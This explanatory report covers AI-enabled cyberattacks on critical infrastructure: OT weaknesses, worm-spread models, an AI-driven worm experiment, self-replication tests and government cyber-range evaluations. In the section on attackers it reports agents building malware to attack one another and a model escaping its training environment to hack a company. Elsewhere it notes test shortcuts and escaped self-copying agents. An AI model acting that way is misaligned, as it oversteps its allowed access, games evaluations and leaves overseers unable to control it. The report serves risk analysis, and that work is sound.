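# Automated hacking by AI, critical infrastructure, and whether cybersecurity must come first

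## What is critical infrastructure, and how do computers control it?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a review of water-system security by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the definition in American law as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The federal government sorts them into 16 sectors, including dams, chemicals, food, finance and emergency services. Federal agencies run some of this infrastructure, and private companies own and run many other parts. Computers control physical equipment in all 16 sectors, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency.

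People who worry about AI and these systems often make two claims together. One is a prediction that automated attacks could disable many systems in a short time, because AI can now do much of the work of breaking into computers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, argues that attacks on infrastructure have so far required rare skills and long preparation, and that AI reduces the need for both. In one attack on Ukraine's power grid, for example, the intruders spent more than six months inside the network preparing a strike that lasted 30 minutes.

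The other claim is that trustworthy cybersecurity is a prerequisite for other measures against the risks of advanced technology. Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann in effect argued this in 2017.

Neither claim implies the other. Even if automated attacks blacked out whole regions, a stockpile of vaccines would still protect people against a pandemic. And a single undetected intruder could defeat a safeguard by falsifying the records that inspectors rely on, even if mass outages never happen. Evidence about outages therefore bears directly on the prediction but only partly on the security-first argument. To judge either claim, it helps to know what an attacker would find inside a typical facility.

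### Inside a water plant

In a town that pumps treated water into a tower, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves, breakers and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level chosen by the plant's engineers. If the water is too low, the PLC starts the pump, then stops it once the tower is full enough. Engineers call this a control loop. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, and the loops run continuously with no person involved. Similar loops elsewhere in the plant add chemicals and keep the pressure steady.

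An operator supervises the PLCs from a control room, using a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The system gathers readings from PLCs all over town by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and shows them on a screen. It might collect new data from each site every five seconds, or every minute. From the same screen, the operator can change a set point or stop a pump. If the link to the control room fails, a PLC can keep running its pump from the program in its own memory.

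The sensors, PLCs, SCADA servers and screens are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The water utility also has information technology (IT), the office computers, servers and networks that handle data such as email and customer billing. Unlike IT, OT once ran on specialized hardware, used its own protocols and had no connection to outside networks. Then cheap, standard network equipment replaced much of the older kind, and utilities connected their control networks to their office networks so that business staff could use the control data.

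That connection gives an intruder one way in. A firewall, a device or program that controls which traffic may pass, should separate the office from the pumps. GAO warns that an attack that begins in the billing department is more likely to reach the treatment process if the firewall is missing or badly configured.

Attackers can also get in through remote access, without going through the office network. Vendors and contractors log in from elsewhere to maintain SCADA systems and update PLCs. The utility's own operators also work remotely, because in some areas one person has to run several small systems many miles apart. Someone has to remember to revoke each person's access when it is no longer needed. At a Kansas facility in March 2019, a former employee used credentials that nobody had revoked to log in to a computer remotely, and threatened the safety of the drinking water. Some utilities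 also leave PLCs directly reachable from the public internet. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* that attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed American water systems in July 2026.

An intruder on the control network can cause two basic failures, which engineers call loss of view and loss of control. Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the state of their equipment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' behavior, uses the term only for a lasting loss that someone has to repair on site, for instance by restarting the equipment or running it manually. The physical process may continue normally during a loss of view, with the tower filling and emptying as usual, but nobody in the control room can tell. Loss of control means that operators can no longer command the equipment,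 so an order to stop the pump has no effect.

An intruder who can issue commands is even more dangerous. According to NIST, they could change instructions or alarm thresholds, which can wreck machinery or endanger lives, or send operators false readings that lead them to take the wrong action. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically also have separate safety systems that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. These systems traditionally had no connection to the main controls, but some newer designs combine the two.

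The usual fallback is for staff to run the equipment by hand. In November 2023, after attackers got into PLCs at a Pennsylvania water authority, staff shut off the affected pumps and then ran them manually, and customers lost no water. This is good evidence that a PLC break-in need not cause an outage, but weaker evidence about what would happen if there were many break-ins at once. GAO cites a Department of Homeland Security warning that a utility might not have enough staff to handle several disruptions manually at the same time. Operators may also lack practice, because a drill means switching off the automation that keeps the water flowing.

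Pipelines, power grids and railways use the same components to control different machinery. A rail control center, for example, collects data from trains, signals and the traction power supply, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. The sectors also depend on one another, because power stations use water for steam and cooling, and water plants use electricity to pump.

### Why operational technology is hard to secure

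A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or their configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability. The usual fix is a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability that attackers learn of before a fix exists is called a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it.

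Central tools install many updates automatically on office computers, but patching a plant's computers usually means downtime. NIST explains that the vendor and the plant must both test an update thoroughly first, and that the plant must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Even a reboot may be unacceptable when the computer is running a continuous physical process. Water utilities find long outages especially hard to arrange, because hospitals and power stations depend on their service. GAO found that some operators therefore decide not to install even vital security fixes. An attacker has little need for a zero-day against such a plant, because it may still have vulnerabilities that the manufacturer announced and patched years ago.

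The age of OT equipment makes this worse. It typically lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT equipment. Some of it runs on operating systems that no longer receive patches, and utilities keep using it because it still works and a replacement would be expensive. Many old controllers also lack the memory or processing power for encryption, activity logs or even password protection. Plants cannot always add their own protection, because some vendors withdraw support from customers who install outside security software without approval.

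Machines exchange messages using rules called protocols. Many older industrial protocols do not check who sent a command or whether someone altered it on the way. A PLC that receives a correctly formed command to stop the pump will obey it, whoever sent it. In February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American infrastructure, warned that intruders can use this weakness to impersonate a device or change a message in transit. An ordinary patch does not help much, because the equipment is working as designed.

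Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why so few plants use them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing center. The barriers included cost and the fear of interruptions. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a cheaper compromise called wrapping, which keeps the old devices and uses a gateway to authenticate and secure traffic between parts of the network. Messages that don't pass through the gateway remain unprotected, so wrapping does less to stop an intruder who is already in the part of the network where those messages travel.

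The last difficulty is the number and size of the organizations involved. Counts of public water systems in the United States range from about 143,000, in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025), to about 153,000, in CISA's *Water and Wastewater Systems Sector*. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* gives roughly 152,000, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives over 148,000.

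All these numbers sound more alarming than they should. The legal definition covers anything that pipes drinking water to at least 15 connections or regularly serves at least 25 people, so a school or a campground can qualify. Only about 49,500 are community systems, which supply the same homes all year. Their sizes are very uneven, as the Congressional Research Service figures show:

| Community water systems | Share of systems | Share of people supplied |
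|---|---|---|
| Serving 3,300 people or fewer | 80.6% | 7.3% |
| Serving 10,000 people or more | under 9.2% | 83.7% |

The number of water systems hacked is a poor measure of harm. An attack could disable thousands of small utilities without cutting off water to most Americans, because fewer than 4,600 larger systems supply nearly 272 million people.

Small water systems are the least able to defend themselves. The largest utilities may employ cybersecurity professionals, but sector representatives told GAO that small and medium-sized ones generally do not. They rely instead on water operators with little or no security training, or on contractors who may be expensive. Some operators assume that nobody would bother to attack a small or rural system. Money is also short, and replacing lead pipes comes before cybersecurity because clean-water rules are binding, while most cybersecurity spending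 is voluntary. In March 2023, EPA interpreted existing law to require cybersecurity assessments at drinking water systems, but it withdrew the requirement seven months later after legal challenges.

EPA has found basic security failures at utilities that never changed the default passwords on their equipment, gave all staff a single shared login, or let former employees keep their access. These vulnerabilities come from how the systems are configured, so software makers can't patch them remotely. They are also the cheapest to fix. This matters for the argument that cybersecurity must come first, because part of the weakness of today's infrastructure comes from neglect, and ordinary care would fix it without any new way of building software.

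### How an intrusion proceeds

Most intrusions follow a similar course. The attacker finds a target, perhaps an organization with a computer that outsiders can reach, and enters through a vulnerability, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a deceptive message. The first computer seldom has much value, so the attacker tries to gain administrators' wider permissions and then moves through the network toward more important machines, which is called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker copies data, locks files or, in OT, changes what the equipment does. MITRE ATT&CK has a more detailed breakdown for industrial systems, with 12 categories of attacker behavior. One covers interfering with control of the industrial process, and another covers blocking the safeguards that should respond when something goes wrong.

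Each stage has traditionally taken skilled people time, which gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. It can examine a network, read the result, choose the next step and try again when something fails. People who predict mass automated attacks assume that agents could carry out all the stages quickly, against many targets in parallel. If they can, a small utility will no longer be protected by being too minor to interest human attackers.

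The final stage, unlike the others, requires an understanding of the physical process as well as the software. Someone who wants to damage a plant has to know, for instance, which pump a given PLC controls and what conditions the machinery can withstand. BlueDot Impact lists the need for this knowledge as one reason attacks on infrastructure have been hard. An attacker who only wants to shut down the utility's office computers doesn't need it.

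## How could automated attacks disable many systems at once?

A break-in at one water utility is a local problem, and neighboring utilities can lend staff and equipment. A national emergency would require many systems to fail at around the same time. Attackers can cause this in four main ways, which they can combine.

The best-known route is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. The attacker releases it once, and each infected machine attacks others. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, as plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

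Attackers could also run many separate intrusions at once, using AI agents for work that would otherwise take a team of people for each target. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which attackers launched 12 waves of attacks with up to eight specialized AI agents. They got into a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, and stole data and passwords. CBINEWS mentions no outages, so the case is better evidence that such attacks can reach many targets than that they can shut them down.

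An attacker who compromises a single supplier can reach thousands of its customers. If attackers tamper with a software update, customers install it because they trust its source. An attacker could also use a vendor's remote access to the plants it maintains. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers.

Finally, attackers can break in quietly over months or years without disrupting the equipment, then act everywhere on the same day. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes a slow worm that hides in normal traffic and accepts new instructions later. The paper estimates that it could take over more than 10 million machines.

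Waiting is risky for the attacker because any victim might notice the intrusion. Suppose an attacker hides in 100 utilities, and each independently has a 1% chance of discovering the intrusion in a given month. The chance that nobody discovers it is about 37% after one month and 0.2% after six. One discovery might end the whole operation if the attacker used the same methods everywhere and the victims share what they find.

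### How fast a worm can spread

The standard model of a worm's spread is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, and N is the number of machines the worm can infect. At the start, each infected machine takes over b new machines per unit of time. The left side, dI/dt, is how fast I grows.

The expression in parentheses is the share of vulnerable machines that are still uninfected. It is close to 1 at first, so the number of infections grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b. Later, more and more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected, and growth stops as I approaches N.

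Staniford and colleagues derived the equation, with different symbols, to explain the Code Red worm of July 2001. They assumed that the worm picks targets at random, that b is the same for every machine, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. When Code Red became active again 11 days later, the value of b that fitted the data was about 60% lower. Owners had apparently fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines, so a random attempt was less likely to hit a vulnerable one. Patching therefore reduces both b and N for this kind of worm.

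The Slammer worm is a good test of the equation because it was so fast. It began to spread on January 25, 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched in its database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more. The researchers counted 74,856 separate addresses in the first 30 minutes, but their monitors could not see every infected machine. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

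If a worm starts on one machine, the equation gives the time to infect half of the N machines as ln(N − 1)/b, or log₂(N − 1) doubling times. For 75,000 machines, that is 16.2 doubling times, or about 138 seconds for Slammer. Infecting 90% would take about 165 seconds.

The real worm took longer, though it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Its growth matched the ideal curve for only about the first 40 seconds, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. Each copy sent out attacks as fast as its internet connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Copies on the same network soon had to share a connection that was already full, so new infections added fewer and fewer attacks. After about three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million attacks per second worldwide and could hardly go faster. Some networks shut down under the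 load.

Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Although the worm contained no instructions to do damage, its traffic alone disrupted bank machines, flights and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

The outcome depends heavily on the doubling time. This table applies the ideal equation to 75,000 machines, starting from one:

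| Doubling time | Half infected after | 90% infected after |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 1 day | 16 days | 19 days |

If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, defenders have most of a day to respond, but little seems to happen for much of that time. After eight hours, the worm has infected only about 256 machines, or 0.3% of the total. Defenders can still protect nearly all the others if they notice the worm then, but they have only a few hours left if they wait until it is obvious.

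The number of vulnerable machines, N, affects the timing much less. Multiplying N by 100 would add fewer than seven doublings, even if b stayed the same. A worm that can infect more kinds of machines therefore does far more damage without taking much longer.

### Shared software and what AI changes

Older worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so they could infect only machines with a matching flaw. The danger was greatest where many organizations ran the same software, which security researchers call a monoculture. Geer explains in *A Rubicon* why spare equipment doesn't solve this. A second pump controller protects well against wear, because the two are unlikely to fail on the same day by chance. But if both run the same software, an attacker can disable both with one exploit. Geer recommends keeping alternatives that work differently, including manual ones, even when they are less efficient.

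AI could weaken the protection that comes from using different software. Nicolas Papernot, who led a worm experiment at the University of Toronto, explains in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that an AI-driven worm can choose its attack to suit each device. It can also exploit mistakes that no patch will fix, such as a password reused across several services. N is then the number of machines with any weakness that the worm can find and use.

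If 1,000 plants buy their software from ten makers in equal numbers, a worm with an exploit for one maker's product can infect at most 100 of them. A program that can find some usable weakness in 60% of plants, whichever maker they chose, can infect 600. The variety of software still slows this program down, because it has to work out a new attack more often. It also cannot operate valves that have to be turned by hand.

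Papernot adds that a neglected machine, such as a coffee shop's outdated computer, becomes useful as a base for attacking something more valuable. The same could be true of a small utility's office computers.

### The Toronto experiment

The Hacker News (2026) explains that earlier "AI worms" were malicious instructions that spread among AI email assistants. In the Toronto experiment, an AI model planned attacks on ordinary computers.

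Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They gave each machine at least one realistic weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. The worm started with no knowledge of the network and used an unmodified open-weight model, released in 2025, to decide what to do. The model fits on one powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, without human help.

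On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (Guan and colleagues also say it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of machines whose weakness it had identified.) Only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. The worm did better overall because other copies tried again.

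Three machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read public information about them during the experiment and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This ability makes the time between announcing a flaw and installing its patch more dangerous.

The network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers made no effort to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Dividing the network, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen passwords and patching would still interrupt its spread.

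In the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm successfully set up its own model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. Because the main runs skipped this step, they may overstate the worm's speed.

Even so, the worm was slow. It took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines also grew at a roughly constant pace at first, whereas the logistic equation predicts an increasing pace. At a constant pace of about three machines a day, infecting half of a network of 75,000 machines would take about 30 years. If the five days instead reflected daily doubling on a logistic curve, it would take about 16 days. An experiment with 33 machines is too small to show which estimate is closer to the truth, and the answer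 matters more than the percentage of machines infected.

Other evidence suggests that the models are improving quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a machine and install a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81%, although Opus 4.6 was copying an open-weight model rather than itself. A small open-weight model that runs on one GPU copied itself in 33% of attempts.

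### Who might launch such an attack?

According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers between 1998 and 2005 regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. The main obstacle is obtaining what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. Even the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017.

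AI could make individuals capable of such attacks again. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. This result is only a rough guide because each round had just 17 to 21 people, and it covers damage to data rather than to water or power supplies. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think that both dates look conservative, because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

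The Toronto worm suggests another way around the obstacle, because it exploited ordinary weaknesses, one machine at a time, and needed no elite exploit. An individual with modest resources might therefore be able to build a slow worm before a fast one.

Criminals have skills and money, but most of them want to make a profit. They can do that by locking the files of many companies, whereas a regional blackout would bring a much stronger police and military response and might stop victims from paying. The greater danger from criminals is probably an attack on office computers that spreads further than they intended.

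States can spend years studying their targets, so they are the attackers best able to compromise a supplier or gain access before an attack. They also have a reason to threaten civilian services, because the threat gives them leverage over an enemy. But they have more to lose from retaliation, and a worm that spreads freely may damage their allies or their own economy.

An AI system acting outside its instructions is the least familiar possibility. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to convert the same software into different programming languages. When they detected conflicting changes, they created self-replicating malware within four hours to attack one another. CBINEWS reports that an OpenAI model escaped its training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts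 AI models, to complete a security evaluation.

In both cases, people gave the systems a task, and the systems attacked something to finish it. The incidents make it plausible that an agent with an ordinary assignment could damage a control network because it was in the way, but they are not evidence that an AI system would set out to black out a city. Papernot stresses that a human has to launch a worm like his, though its copies then spread without further orders.

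### Could military AI agents get out of control?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build fully autonomous hacking agents and could lose control of them. They argue that the results could be catastrophic even if the agents are not superintelligent.

They argue that AI tools can already carry out every stage of an intrusion except the last, so building a complete agent is mainly a matter of connecting the parts. They predict that states will aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water to coerce their enemies, and that an arms race will push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. Some smaller states may want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government. An escaped agent could then copy itself around the world. Unlike a physical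 weapon, it would not run out of fuel or ammunition, and defenders would have to find every copy.

Experiments since 2025 have strengthened the argument about copying. The Toronto worm had no central computer that defenders could switch off, and its surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Dubber and Lazar also predicted that an agent could split its model among many computers. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since split a model among 15 cheap television boxes. Together, the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and several hundred such answers would take more than a week.

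It is less clear whether the parts would work together. An agent that succeeded at each of seven stages 90% of the time would complete all seven in only 48% of attempts. Repeated attempts can make up for this, as they did in Toronto, but they also give defenders more to notice. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic is easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield, because it follows strict rules and carries labels. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did great damage without being able to adapt.

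That reply works well for moving through networks and erasing data, but less well for the last stage, in which the agent has to interfere with a physical process. Dubber and Lazar concede that AI can't yet do this stage reliably. In their detailed example, an agent wipes an electoral commission's servers and backups eight days before a vote, but this is an attack on IT, which is an easier target than a power station.

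Another problem with the dead hand is that it deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes in it, yet a state that demonstrates its secret exploits allows the enemy to fix them. Dubber and Lazar make a similar point when they explain why a ban would be hard to verify. A state could announce the system without revealing how it works, but the enemy would have less reason to believe the announcement.

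Their argument gives good reason to fear an agent that is hard to remove. It doesn't establish that the agent could cause a mass outage, because that depends on the physical stage of the attack, which they leave unresolved.

### What slows every route

An AI-driven worm needs much more computing power than Slammer, whose code was 376 bytes long. The Toronto model required a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few small utilities are likely to own. Captured machines without such a GPU sent queries to a captured machine that had one, so a firewall that blocks these connections can cut off a copy of the worm from its model. Parallel intrusions also need computing power, but the attacker can rent it. If the attacker uses a commercial model, its provider can close the account. Computing needs matter least for an attack through a supplier, because the supplier's update system delivers the malicious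 software.

Detection is a more general obstacle. According to 张, Anthropic expects infected devices to receive model files of several gigabytes and to contact devices they don't normally talk to, which internet providers could notice. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without timely detection. They add that a careful agent would install the full model only on powerful machines and put small programs elsewhere, as the Toronto worm roughly did. The thefts show how poorly many networks are monitored, but a worm has to avoid notice on every network it enters, for days or weeks. An attack through a supplier can move faster, but a customer who tests the supplier's update before installing it may find the problem and warn others.

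The last obstacle is that attackers need to understand the physical process they are targeting, and they have more to learn with each added target. An exploit for a common controller may work in 500 plants, but the controller may run different equipment with different limits in each one. CBINEWS reports that John Hultquist, a chief analyst at Google, said industrial systems used to be safer because so few people understood them, and that AI agents can now learn how they work on an attacker's behalf. His argument is a good one for general knowledge, such as how a type of controller works. But to learn which pump a particular controller runs, an agent still has to find the plant's own documents or observe its equipment, and it has to do this at each plant.

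An attacker who only wants to stop the equipment can skip much of this, because erasing the control-room computers at 50 water plants takes little understanding of their pumps. The PLCs might keep the pumps running. Where they don't, the outcome depends on whether each plant has enough trained people to run the pumps by hand.

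## How much of a network intrusion can AI carry out alone in tests?

An attacker who wants to erase the control-room computers at 50 water plants has to break into 50 networks. An AI agent that could break in without human help would save the attacker much of that work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window, moved on to hacking puzzles, and now also uses simulated company networks. AI developers and private companies run similar tests, some of which measure whether a model can write a working exploit.

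### Puzzles, exploits and cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 such challenges at four levels of difficulty, the highest of which corresponds to more than ten years of experience. No model could solve an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

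Each puzzle tests one or two skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that five models tried forbidden or unintended shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs. A score that includes successful shortcuts can overstate the skill the puzzle is meant to measure, but it may still be a fair sign of danger, since a real attacker wouldn't be bound by the test's rules.

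Exploit-development benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. One, ExploitBench, uses 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. MindFort, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The model also found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in pre-release testing, which is a different skill from exploiting a flaw it has been given.

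A test on which a model scores perfectly can't measure further improvement. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's scores on two harder tests, 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months and 42.4% on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model's training data may have included information about the older ones. In the second case, 39% is the better guide to how it would handle a new vulnerability. That is still high enough to matter to a plant that has to wait weeks for an outage before it can install a patch. But ExploitBench covers browser software, so it is weak evidence of how well the model could attack a pump controller.

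A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks. AISI gives an agent a goal, such as obtaining a protected piece of data, and the agent works toward it alone over many steps. This is harder than a puzzle because one failure can end the whole attack. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of successful attacks. For example, if an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and any failure ends it, an agent that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will complete 30% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 98.4% of the time will complete 60%.

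### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

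AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The evidence that models had gained a new ability is much stronger, since no earlier model had finished at all.

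The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers would find it hard to limit hacking skill without also limiting abilities their customers want.

The Last Ones was an easy target, however. AISI had built a chain of vulnerabilities into the network, and the agent started with access to it. The network had no live defenders or defensive tools, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even the ability to attack weakly defended networks is worrying for the many small utilities that lack basic protection.

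### How fast is this ability growing?

AISI tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the calculation.

First, AISI assigns a human completion time to each of its puzzles. It timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the puzzles and uses the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons:

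H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. Its latest estimate, from February 2026, is 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At the newer rate, the time horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one. Leaving out any one model changes the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research group that measures time horizons for software engineering in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

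Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. At the February rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about five doublings, or 23 months, but Mythos Preview came out little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time, but the newer models were still clearly ahead of both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

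The measure had also begun to fail. AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't use the puzzles to measure how far a model's abilities extend beyond that. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time, which makes them understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress up to early 2026 reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for predicting later progress, which required harder tests to measure.

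### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network where nobody had planted a route.

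The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its main defenses. The corporate, management and research computers have separate systems for managing accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one group does not automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages harder to forge. Endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity on each computer and tries to block it.

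The agent started with a connection to the network but no password for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research computers, and it received no other guidance. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

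An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

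These results are much more consistent than those from The Last Ones. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent runs, its true success rate on the same range is probably at least 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This matters because an agent that can only follow known methods will get stuck when a network has no known weakness.

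AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Solving Zero Energy is closer to the second.

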